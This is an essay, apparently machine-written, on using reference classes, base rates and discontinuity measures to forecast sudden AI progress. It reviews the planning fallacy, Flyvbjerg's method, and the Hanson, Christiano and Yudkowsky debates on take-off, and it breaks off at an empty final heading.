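# Reference classes and outlier events in forecasting sudden AI progress

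## Reference classes, base rates and what counts as a jump

To judge how likely a sudden jump in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) is, forecasters compare it with past developments such as the arrival of nuclear weapons, the industrial revolution, and the ordinary yearly improvement of ships or telegraph cables. These comparisons give very different answers, and much of the disagreement about AI progress is about which of them to trust. The question usually comes up when developers have released a series of AI systems, each a little better than the last on some test, and then one scores far above the earlier trend. Forecasters must then decide what to expect of the next system.

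A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Suppose that twenty earlier systems landed as far above their trends as a new system has, and that in fifteen of those cases the next system fell back to the old trend. The base rate of falling back is then 75 per cent, and a forecaster who starts from that number takes the outside view. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the causes in the particular case, asking what the developers changed, what resources it took and whether they can do it again.

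### The planning fallacy

Both ideas grew out of research on planning. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) divided what a forecaster knows into case data and base-rate data. For a new novel, the case data are the author, the style and the plot, and the base-rate data are the sales of novels in general. People lean on case data even when they are scarce and unreliable. One result is the planning fallacy, in which planners underestimate how long a job will take even though they know their earlier jobs ran late. Part of the cause is that few people can tell from a plan how much small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten such possible mishaps, each independent and with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

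Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the bias in 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5, excluding four who still had not finished two semesters later. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted an average of only 48.6 days. Their best estimates correlated strongly with the actual times (0.77), so the inside view was informative about which students would take longer, even though it badly underestimated how long they would take overall. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers had students connect their past experience with the new prediction.

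Kahneman and Tversky had already proposed a correction that uses both kinds of data. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate, finds the average of the reference class, and moves the estimate towards that average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between such predictions and their outcomes. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. This gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and a corrected estimate of 8,800 copies. If his predictions were uncorrelated with sales, the corrected estimate would be the average of 4,000.

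This procedure will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this objection but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly marking many others as exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher, but a weaker one where one missed case does more harm than a hundred false alarms. They also noted that decisions often depend on extreme outcomes, and that for these decisions the range around the best estimate matters more than the estimate itself. That range should stay wide, because under standard statistical assumptions a correlation of 0.4 between predictions and outcomes makes it only 8 per cent narrower than the spread of the whole class.

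### Reference class forecasting on large projects

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for public works. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) has the forecaster choose a class of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. The forecaster then works out the distribution of their outcomes and places the new project in it. Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members, including an expert on curricula, expected to need between 18 and 30 months. The expert then tried to recall similar teams, and said that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

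For British roads, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues used 172 completed projects. Four in five had overrun their budgets by 32 per cent or less, so a planner who wants an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget adds 32 per cent, and a £100 million motorway becomes a £132 million one. For rail the addition is 57 per cent. When reviewers applied it to the second line of the Edinburgh tram in 2004, the promoter's total of roughly £320 million rose to £400 million. (Flyvbjerg gives no final cost for the line, so the case illustrates the method without testing it.)

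Reference class forecasting suits transport projects unusually well because many have been finished and their final costs are known. The forecasts have also been too low decade after decade. Rail projects cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast, and cost forecasts for transport projects did not improve over seventy years of data. Because the errors are so stable, old cases are a fair guide to new ones. Company accounts provide similar data. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) compares analysts' forecasts for Amazon with a class of 1,073 firms, and finds that only about one in five achieved the growth that the most optimistic analyst predicted.

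Quick feedback also helps. According to Kahneman and Tversky, when people give a range that they are 98 per cent sure contains some quantity, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25 per cent of the time. But weather forecasters who predicted the next day's temperature missed about as often as they said they would. They see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the result a day later.

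Forecasters of new technologies have few similar past cases to draw on. Flyvbjerg warned that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Nuclear fusion is a current example, since there are no past fusion power plants to average over. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how programmes such as Britain's STEP build a mixed class from fission plants, big scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recommends the outside view in his essay *Planning Fallacy* as a fairly reliable cure for that bias, provided the project is "broadly similar" to earlier ones. Most of the debate about AI is over whether it meets that condition.

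### The reference class problem

Even with good data, someone has to choose the reference class. The British scheme counts guided buses on wheels as road projects and guided buses on tracks as rail. At the 80 per cent level, a £100 million bus project therefore needs £132 million if it is classed as road and £157 million if it is classed as rail. A planner could defend either budget for an unusual hybrid.

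Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), John Venn pointed out that any single event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. Probability theory limits how these frequencies can relate to each other, but it doesn't determine which class to use. If few projects are both bus schemes and tracked schemes, a forecaster could know the exact chance of an overrun in each class and still be able to infer very little about the chance for a tracked bus. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That is sensible up to a point, but each narrowing leaves fewer cases to estimate from, and the narrowest class contains only the event to be forecast.

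Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the problem, because the other main interpretations of probability either face versions of it or give too little guidance to be useful. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently for somebody who makes predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. A forecaster of the next AI system is predicting a single case. That system is the next model from its developer, the next entry on a particular test, a new computing product and a new technology, and there is no reason to expect jumps to be equally common in all four classes.

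### Measuring a jump

Some of the difficulty yields to a change of units. Kahneman and Tversky observed that development projects too different to compare in cost may be comparable in percentage overrun. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did something similar for technological progress by measuring it in years. A discontinuity, in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), is progress far above what one would have expected from extrapolating the past trend, and its size is the number of years by which it came early:

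size = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new device takes it to 800. The measure has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of 100 years or more as large. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation, which is a matter of judgement.

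The size of a discontinuity in years depends on how fast progress was before it. A move from 600 to 800 is a gain of only a third, but it counts as 95 years because earlier progress had been so slow. On a test where scores double every year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a result about 1,000 times higher than expected, so a field can move extremely fast without ever having one. The size also depends on the curve the forecaster fits to the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern* was roughly 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially (by a constant percentage a year), but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth rate had itself been rising.

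The base rate of discontinuities also depends on whether one counts trends or data points. AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. In its survey, 32 per cent of trends had at least one large and robust discontinuity, but on average only 1.4 per cent of the new data points in a trend were such discontinuities.

### Four readings of a surprising point

Even when we have measured a discontinuity well, we don't know what will come next. Suppose test scores have been rising by 10 points a year. Last year's best system scored 100, and this year's scores 150 instead of the expected 110 or so. By the formula above, it is four years early.

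The 150 may be a measurement error. Perhaps the test questions had leaked into the system's training material, and on a clean test it would score only about 110. AI Impacts suspected bad data in the history of cotton gins, where inventions from 1747 and 1788 each look more than a thousand years ahead of trend, quite possibly because so little information survives about earlier gins.

The score may also be correct and the system a single outlier, with other systems continuing along the old trend below it. Its developers may have spent a sum that nobody will spend again. On a graph that shows only records, such an outlier appears as a step followed by a long flat stretch, because a record cannot fall. The steamship *Great Eastern* produced a stretch like this, since shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger ship.

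After a level shift, every later system stays 40 points above the old trend line, and progress continues at the old rate. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive. Later bombs did not return to the old trend, so this was at least a level shift.

In a slope change, the trend continues at a new rate. Airspeed records rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set a record in 1956, and by an average of 129 a year afterwards. The 1956 flight was also a discontinuity, equal to 19 years of progress at the old rate, or about 300 miles per hour. At the new average rate, records would rise by more than that within three years. A slope can also change without a jump, and the first point after the change may then hardly look surprising.

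Statisticians use the term structural break for level shifts and slope changes alike, because the trend has different parameters before and after some date. The forecasts for the imagined graph come out as follows, if the new slope is the 50 points gained in the last year:

| Reading of the 150 | Next year's system | System five years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 120 | 160 |
| Single outlier | 120 | 160 |
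| Level shift | 160 | 200 |
| Slope change | 200 | 400 |

On the day of release, the graph is identical under all four readings. Repeating the test may expose an error within a week. To distinguish the other three, a forecaster needs either later scores, to which statisticians can apply formal tests, or inside knowledge of how the developers reached 150. The choice of reading also determines which earlier data points belong in the same reference class as the next one. The earlier yearly gains are still the best guide available after an outlier, but they are mostly irrelevant after a slope change.

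### Fast and discontinuous

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or transforms the economy. A take-off is fast if the change takes little time and discontinuous if it departs from the earlier trend, so a smooth take-off can still be very fast. People often confuse the two claims.

A quantity that follows the formula 100 ÷ (100 − t), where t is the year, is 1 in year 0, 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75 and 8 halfway through year 87. This curve is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula goes to infinity in year 100, so any real process must leave the curve before then. The curve has no sudden step, but a forecaster who had timed the first doubling and assumed that every later one would also take 50 years would record a 25-year discontinuity in year 75, while one who had guessed the right formula would record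 none.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world economic output over the past 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbolic curve. One can describe the industrial revolution as part of a single accelerating trend or, on a scale of millennia, as a sudden explosion. The essay agrees with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described AI as "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". It reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, with a sudden step either in what AI can do or in how quickly AI improves. This definition is broader than AI Impacts', because a sudden change in the rate of progress qualifies even if no single system arrives years ahead of trend.

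For somebody preparing for take-off, the continuous and discontinuous versions differ in what comes before the most powerful systems. Christiano expects AI that makes the economy grow by about 50 per cent a year to arrive before AI that makes it grow by 100 per cent, probably by a matter of years. A discontinuous take-off could skip the intermediate stage. But the essay's definition of a continuous take-off explicitly does not require a gap of years, and a take-off in which the intermediate systems come and go quickly still counts.

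## The view that a jump is one more data point in a broad class

Forecasters who expect a continuous take-off usually place AI in a very broad class, such as all technologies or all innovations. Large jumps are rare in these classes, and one more jump hardly changes the rate. If an AI system scores far above trend, these forecasters treat it as an occasional exception and still expect ordinary progress from the next one. Anyone who expects another jump has to show that AI differs from the rest of the class.

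### Robin Hanson and tested abstractions

The economist Robin Hanson argued for a broad class in late 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself could go from insignificant to more powerful than the rest of the world, perhaps within a week and perhaps over two years. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI rising this suddenly at less than 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent. Hanson reckoned that the AI's abilities would have to double about sixty times, far more growth in so short a time than most AI researchers or growth economists would expect.

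Hanson began with how people can reason about an event that has never happened. They understand new things through abstractions, which keep some details and drop the rest. A hammer's length, head weight and recoil matter for working out how hard it hits, while its colour and texture matter for judging it as a wall decoration. Neither description is deeper than the other. But people can invent abstractions without limit, so Hanson wanted each one to work on familiar cases before anyone applied it to remote ones. If an astronomer explains distant voids in the universe by a new kind of matter, the sensible next step is to look for that matter nearby.

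For AI, Hanson recommended the economics of growth and innovation, which thousands of researchers had tested on real economies over decades. Yudkowsky preferred the idea of "optimization power", the ability to hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities, which rested on a handful of events, most of them in the remote past. Hanson has kept to his position, and in *Vet Abstractions* he calls the use of untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

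Hanson relied on economic studies of the sizes of innovations, which he took to show that progress comes mostly in small pieces. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If a few big insights could set off runaway self-improvement, his team was well placed to do it. Instead he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

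One failed team is weak evidence, and Hanson chose it because it was the closest case he knew of. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did little to improve the abilities of the people building them.

Hanson also expected small innovations to spread between competitors. He argued that the best competitor pulls far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, but stays close to the others when they can copy its work or share its standards. The gains from farming and industry were much more widely shared than those from earlier transitions, and he attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. If AI is similar, a developer with a good new idea will lead only until its rivals learn of it.

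Hanson accepted that an AI able to change its own design would be a new cause of growth. But dozens of such causes have come and gone over the last few million years, often reinforcing each other, and by his count growth sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. If there had been sixty causes, three speed-ups would make the base rate 5 per cent. Hanson gave no list, and the rate depends heavily on what counts as a separate cause. He described the historical record as a useful but weak starting point, which seems fair.

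Yudkowsky's main objection was that Hanson had nearly settled the question when he chose the class. Someone who groups brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together because growth speeds up in each, he argued, has already assumed that they work alike. He compared predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people with predicting it from knowledge of what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method works even for a poison nobody has drunk before. He also asked how Hanson would have predicted human intelligence using only abstractions testable before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it decently.

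This concession means that well-tested ideas can miss the largest changes, but it doesn't show that untested ideas do better. For every new theory that would have predicted humans, presumably many others would have predicted something else, and an observer without test cases could not have known which was right.

By 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky had narrowed much of the dispute to how large the remaining discoveries about building a mind would be. Hanson said that to prove him wrong, one team would have to find an insight so powerful that its AI could find the next one faster than all the other teams combined, and then repeat this. He thought that unlikely because most successes in AI had come from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions. Yudkowsky answered that the body has one heart, not a hundred little ones, and that intelligence also seems to consist of a few major systems.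 He expected the first prototype that really worked to have a large advantage.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson again says that AI is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough to arrive without much warning. His argument is about the size of the steps, not how quickly they follow each other.

### Do inventions change the larger trends?

In January 2010 a pseudonymous writer on an internet forum challenged readers to find any reference class in which superhuman AI would be likely. The writer claimed that beliefs in the coming of a new world had failed every time, and that predictions based on technologies nowhere near existing had almost never succeeded.

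Readers responded with classes of their own. They noted that the industrial revolution did bring a new world, and that flying machines belong to the class of things people said science would never achieve. Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" in a remark that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. The number of possible classes is unlimited, so each side can always answer with another. An earlier discussion on the same forum, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, includes a suggestion to intersect the competing classes and use the smaller, more relevant class that remains. For AI, this might mean technologies that are heavily funded and already work in part. This removes the silliest classes but, like Reichenbach's advice, soon leaves too few cases.

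Another participant argued that even successful inventions do not change larger trends. Flight did not raise the trend rate of economic growth. Nuclear weapons did not change international relations much, because a country's power still depended on the size of its economy, its military spending and its population. Throughout, economies kept growing at about 3 per cent a year and violence slowly declined, possibly because people adapt to new inventions. On this argument, an unprecedented invention may well arrive, but a forecaster should still bet against it changing the larger trends.

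The critic objected most sharply to the nuclear example, arguing that countries had stopped declaring war on each other and had fought no more total wars, and that this was a very large change in international relations. The defender answered that Rome and Britain had also presided over long periods of peace, and that small wars continued. They had no agreed measure of international relations, so each could see the trend they expected in the same sixty years.

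The same critic pointed out that aeroplanes continued an existing trend in transport speeds, which had accompanied economic growth. The defender took this as support, because it meant flight had merely continued a trend. But if the trend depends on a regular supply of inventions as important as flight, its steadiness is not evidence that flight was unimportant. Without aeroplanes, transport speeds might have levelled off.

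The defender also admitted that the industrial revolution was a better counterexample, though hardly a single event. This exception is serious because people who worry about take-off are worried about a change on that scale. A class that contains one such change in a few centuries suggests that these changes are rare, though how rare is very uncertain. It does not support the conclusion that inventions never alter the larger trends.

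### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

A low rate is more convincing if there is a reason for it, and Paul Christiano gave one in 2018 and returned to it in 2021. When many people are trying to improve something valuable, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version before anybody builds the impressive one. Investors notice the earlier version, competitors improve on it, and the final step is small. Jumps should therefore occur mostly in measures that few people have been trying to improve.

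Besides counting past jumps, a forecaster can check how much effort developers had already put into the measure. A sudden gain is much more surprising on a measure that several well-funded companies have competed over for years than on a test that developers had ignored, where it may only mean that they have started to pay attention.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) uses similar reasoning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. One common argument for a jump is that software is easy to copy, so the world could go from one AGI system to a huge number almost at once. AI Impacts replies that developers can also put a new audio player on millions of machines quickly, but on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Easy copying makes an existing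 jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

A second example concerns thresholds. Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun becomes a hundred times more useful at 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to develop the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed would jump a great deal, but value for money would barely rise because the better gun would also be much more expensive. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument that it has not tested widely. The argument does fit nuclear weapons, which were far ahead of trend in explosive power per weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

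So competition smooths some measures but can cause jumps in others. When a prize attracts a lot of money to one technical goal, progress towards that goal may become very uneven, even while the value customers get for their money rises gradually. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for AI's economic value than for its scores on any particular test.

It also depends on the slightly worse version being useful. Half a word processor is no use to a writer, and a boat that can almost reach the next island is no use for the crossing. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. A chain reaction sustains itself only if each fission causes on average at least one more, so a pile of uranium just below that point can't work as a slightly weaker bomb. Governments put an enormous effort into these weapons, but money and competition can't create intermediate steps that are physically impossible.

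AI has so far looked more like the audio player. Developers have sold partly capable systems for years and used the income and experience to build better ones. Christiano's argument would fail if some further ability gave almost no benefit until it was nearly complete, and then gave a very large one. Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence is like this, and the broad class can't settle the question.

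### Special reasons for AGI to jump

AI Impacts put the burden of proof on those who expect a jump. As of 2018, it had verified about five advances across all of technology that were each worth more than ten years of earlier progress. It then reviewed eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception, found none compelling, and described the question as open.

A jump near AGI is even less likely than the low rate suggests, because it has to happen at a particular moment. Suppose a field has a one-in-four chance of a large jump at some time in its history. The chance that the jump comes just as machines reach human-level ability is much smaller, unless something about that level makes jumps likely.

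One proposed reason to expect a jump is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm. Inventors may find a simple technology in one or two steps, and if it is also valuable, each step may bring huge progress. People who take this idea seriously point out that evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, and that the kind of thinking needed to play the board game Go may be most of what many other intellectual tasks require. They also suggest that deep learning, the method behind current AI, may already be the algorithm. That would weaken the case for a jump, because the remaining work would mostly be adding hardware and making adjustments, and hardware usually improves gradually.

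AI Impacts answers that society has invented many simple things and that large jumps are rare, so even simple inventions must usually arrive without a jump. Someone who thinks that intelligence is simpler than every earlier invention needs a strong reason to believe it. AI Impacts would change its mind if there were good evidence both that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps.

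Another reason is that AGI might "start high". The first item of any kind takes the number of such items from zero to one, which is more progress than in all earlier history. AI Impacts considers such cases uninteresting and excludes them from its base rate. But a new invention can also go from nothing to a high level on other measures. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an insect-sized one first. The first AGI might likewise start with a high level of some socially important ability, with no earlier trend for forecasters to extrapolate.

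AI Impacts replies that an important ability nearly always contributes to some broader goal that people were already pursuing and measuring. If an AGI suddenly had a trait that would transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit should jump too. If no broader measure jumps, the new trait can't have been very important. Since large jumps in broad measures are rare, technologies must seldom start at a high level in any way that matters.

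AI Impacts' own example weakens that reply. It describes nuclear weapons as arguably very important but not obviously a jump in cost-effectiveness. If both are true, an invention can be very important while a broad measure of value for money stays close to its trend. Once a single aircraft could destroy a city, governments had to plan for that whether or not destruction had become cheaper. AI Impacts could answer that explosive power per weight was also an existing measure, and that it did jump. But then forecasters have to watch many narrower measures, and can't dismiss a new ability because the broadest ones look smooth.

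### Does a broad class hide the relevant cases?

A reference class is useful because cases that look alike usually share the hidden causes that determine their outcomes. The outside view works well for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping differs from last year's no more than earlier years differed from each other. Cotton gins, telegraph cables and atomic bombs share much less, and the average for a class that contains them may hide a small group in which jumps are common.

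Some arithmetic shows how much it could conceal. If every jump in the broad class came from one subclass, then

highest possible rate in the subclass = overall rate ÷ share of cases in the subclass

Suppose that 1 per cent of all inventions cause a large jump. If one invention in five is as simple as the supposed algorithm for intelligence, at most 5 per cent of these simple inventions can have caused jumps, and AI Impacts' reply succeeds. If only one in fifty is that simple, the rate among them could be as high as 50 per cent. A low overall rate therefore limits the possible rate in a large subclass much more than in a small one.

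Anyone who wants to use a small subclass should define it before checking which cases jumped, because it is always possible to find something that a few jumps have in common. A class of "inventions that opened up a new physical effect" must include the many effects that took decades to become useful, as well as nuclear weapons. This class may be the right one if AGI requires a principle quite unlike those in present neural networks. If developers can reach AGI by improving existing systems, the broad class is probably a better guide.

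### Which trend continued?

Defenders of the broad class often say that a trend continued despite a surprising invention. How often this is true depends on how broad a trend they choose. AI Impacts expects more jumps in miles per dollar for one brand of scooter than for scooters generally, and fewer still for transport of any kind. A broad measure combines many products, so a jump in one of them is hard to see in the total.

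Sometimes the broad measure is the right one. Computations per dollar rose at almost the same rate before and after the invention of the MOSFET, an important new type of transistor, in 1959. People who buy computers want computations and don't much care about the transistors, so the smooth trend is the relevant one for them.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, is a more doubtful case. Suppose an economy makes 100 loaves of bread at £1 each and one computer at £100, and later makes the same loaves at the same price but 1,000 computers at 10p each. Output has grown 500-fold at the old prices but only doubled at the new ones, because the original computer now counts for just 10p. As *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* explains, statisticians usually calculate real GDP with fairly recent prices, so the goods that technology has changed most get the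 least weight. Smooth GDP growth is therefore poor evidence that flight or computers changed little.

A steady trend can also depend on rapidly changing inputs. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, observes that income per person has grown at a constant rate for about 80 years while the number of researchers has grown exponentially. One explanation is that new ideas are getting harder to find, so sustaining the same growth rate takes more and more researchers. Supporters of the broad class can fairly say that a huge increase in research did not produce a jump. But if AI systems could do the research, the supply of researchers might grow far faster than it did over that period, and the old growth rate would be a poor guide. Open Philanthropy concludes that AI-driven explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible.

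The shape of the trend matters as much as its breadth. *1960* (2019) describes a long-run growth curve so persistent that an economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England could have extended it and predicted infinite output in the early 21st century. The essay's title dates the end of this trend to 1960. The steady growth of recent decades is surprising compared with that accelerating curve, yet steady growth of about 3 per cent was the trend that the forum participant thought no invention could disturb.

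An accelerating curve can make large jumps impossible to record. Grace (2020) points out that the hyperbolic trend that reduces the *Great Eastern*'s lead to 11 or 13 years would have reached infinity about that many years later, so no ship could have scored much higher. The curve made the ship look almost normal but was badly wrong about the next forty years. A forecaster who had treated the ship as an outlier and expected ordinary ships to follow would have done well.

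## The view that a striking case shows what the next one will be like

Forecasters who expect a sudden take-off usually argue from a few dramatic cases, sometimes just one. They think the cause of a past jump matters more than how often jumps happen. If the same cause is present in AI, they may learn more from one precedent than from a hundred ordinary inventions. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this view, and his two main precedents are human evolution and the nuclear chain reaction.

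### Drawing from the same barrel

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for some forecasts. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he answers the forum writer who had dismissed superhuman AI as one more failed prophecy. He imagines a student who planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. If the student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early, the best forecast is still about 1 day early, whatever reasons the student gives for why this time will be different. The new assignment is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other, so Yudkowsky compares it to one more ball drawn from a barrel after many earlier draws.

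He thought the data on AI were nothing like this, and gave Hanson's figures as an example. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, farming societies every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From these four cases, which don't all measure the same thing, Hanson projected that the next mode of growth would double every week or two.

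Yudkowsky found the projection interesting but objected to Hanson's warning that people who adjusted it for special features of AI would probably make it worse. The evidence for that warning came from experiments on tasks such as homework and Christmas shopping. These show that people plan badly, but they fall far short of showing that studying the causes of AI progress makes forecasts worse. Hanson protested that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the discussion, and Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't.

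### Reference class tennis

If everyone can choose a reference class, Yudkowsky could choose one containing the origin of life and the point at which human design began to compete with evolution. Both greatly changed how complicated things come to exist, so a forecaster using this class would expect self-improving AI to transform everything. Yudkowsky wanted to show how easily a player of reference class tennis can answer one class with another, and he did not want anyone to use this one.

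People can also keep choosing comparisons after the event. If one AI project suddenly overtakes the rest of the world, they can say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they can compare it to the invention of farming, and if nothing happens, they can say that the prediction resembled the prophecy of the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. But a forecaster needs to know beforehand which comparison to trust. In practice, as Yudkowsky had objected to Hanson, people choose a comparison based on their beliefs about the causes.

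Yudkowsky and Hanson ran into the same problem when discussing aliens. Hanson thought the obvious reference class for a first meeting with aliens was earlier meetings between human societies. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead take a trend of such meetings becoming more peaceful as technology advances, and extend it to predict extremely peaceful aliens.

His remedy was to remove the labels, list the underlying events as bare facts, and ask how much they imply about the new case. He expected this to support only weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly within a single project. Vagueness is sensible when there is little evidence, but vague predictions are hard to test, which caused trouble later.

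### Human evolution

By Yudkowsky's rough estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10 per cent of humans' effect on the world. The difference must come from a fairly small change, because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Natural selection also shaped human brains for chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could later do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which none of our ancestors had practised. So for at least one kind of mind, a small change in design greatly widens what it can do. AI developers might come across another such mind, and they could then give it a hundred times as much computing power.

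The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a written debate in which he and Christiano argued about this precedent (MIRI 2021). Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for what humans turned out to be good at. Progress can be gradual on the trait that evolution selects for and very abrupt on any other. Chimpanzees are hopeless engineers because they were never selected for engineering, not because such selection failed until humans appeared. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage. If broad ability is useful, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get some of it early.

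Christiano also pointed out that the strength of the human precedent is limited by how plausible the alternative explanation already was. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, there was a 50 per cent chance that evolution's neglect of engineering would produce a jump like the human one. Then seeing the jump can at most double the odds that intelligence is inherently jumpy. If the chance was only 10 per cent, seeing the jump could multiply the odds by up to ten.

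Yudkowsky did not find Christiano's account very plausible. He distrusted theories that explain away the few awkward cases we have, and he thought Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently. For a gradual take-off, developers would first have to find a kind of AI general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to go much further. We know human generality is possible because humans exist, but in 2021 nobody had seen this intermediate kind. The partly capable systems that developers have sold since then are at least candidates.

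The human precedent is also less sudden than it appears. Christiano estimated that humans took a few hundred thousand years to transform their own abilities, about as long as evolution needed to improve thinking noticeably. He expected AI to overtake human researchers in the same way, when it was making progress about as fast as they were. He thought AI's impact would then double in roughly a year, not in weeks.

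Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds research on AI risk, thought the disagreement might be about the role of culture. One side holds that evolution happened to produce the core of general reasoning, while the other holds that human brains only became good enough to accumulate knowledge across generations, and that this cultural knowledge eventually let people build spaceships. Both accounts are consistent with the small gap between humans and chimpanzees. If the second is right, human history is a precedent for a change in the speed of progress, but not for a sudden leap in the ability of a single mind.

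### The nuclear chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A pile that starts with N fissions therefore has

fissions after n generations = N × kⁿ

If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows until something stops it. Here are two piles that start with 1,000 fissions each:

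| Generation | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 905 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 148,000 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | 22 million |

The piles' multiplication factors differ by only 0.2%, and after a hundred generations their activity is still similar. After ten thousand, the reaction in one has died out, while the other is thousands of times more active than at the start.

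Christiano had argued that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky used the Chicago pile to reply that this could be true and still give almost no warning. In this analogy, k for AI would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible without human help. He noted that a pile that was not quite critical existed an hour before the first critical one. The mediocre self-improver might likewise come a month or an hour before the great one.

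But AI progress also has a steady outside source, because human researchers keep adding improvements of their own. If an outside source starts S new fissions in every generation and k stays below 1, the pile settles at

steady level = S ÷ (1 − k)

The pile runs at twice the level of the source when k is 0.5, ten times when k is 0.9, and a hundred times when k is 0.99. If AI works similarly, each human improvement would count for two, then ten, then a hundred as k rose, and people would see progress speed up before the threshold. They would have years of warning if k rose slowly, but none if one new design took it from 0.5 to 1.1. The existence of a threshold therefore can't settle the argument about take-off, because both sides can accept it and still disagree about how fast k will rise.

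### Why nuclear weapons came so suddenly

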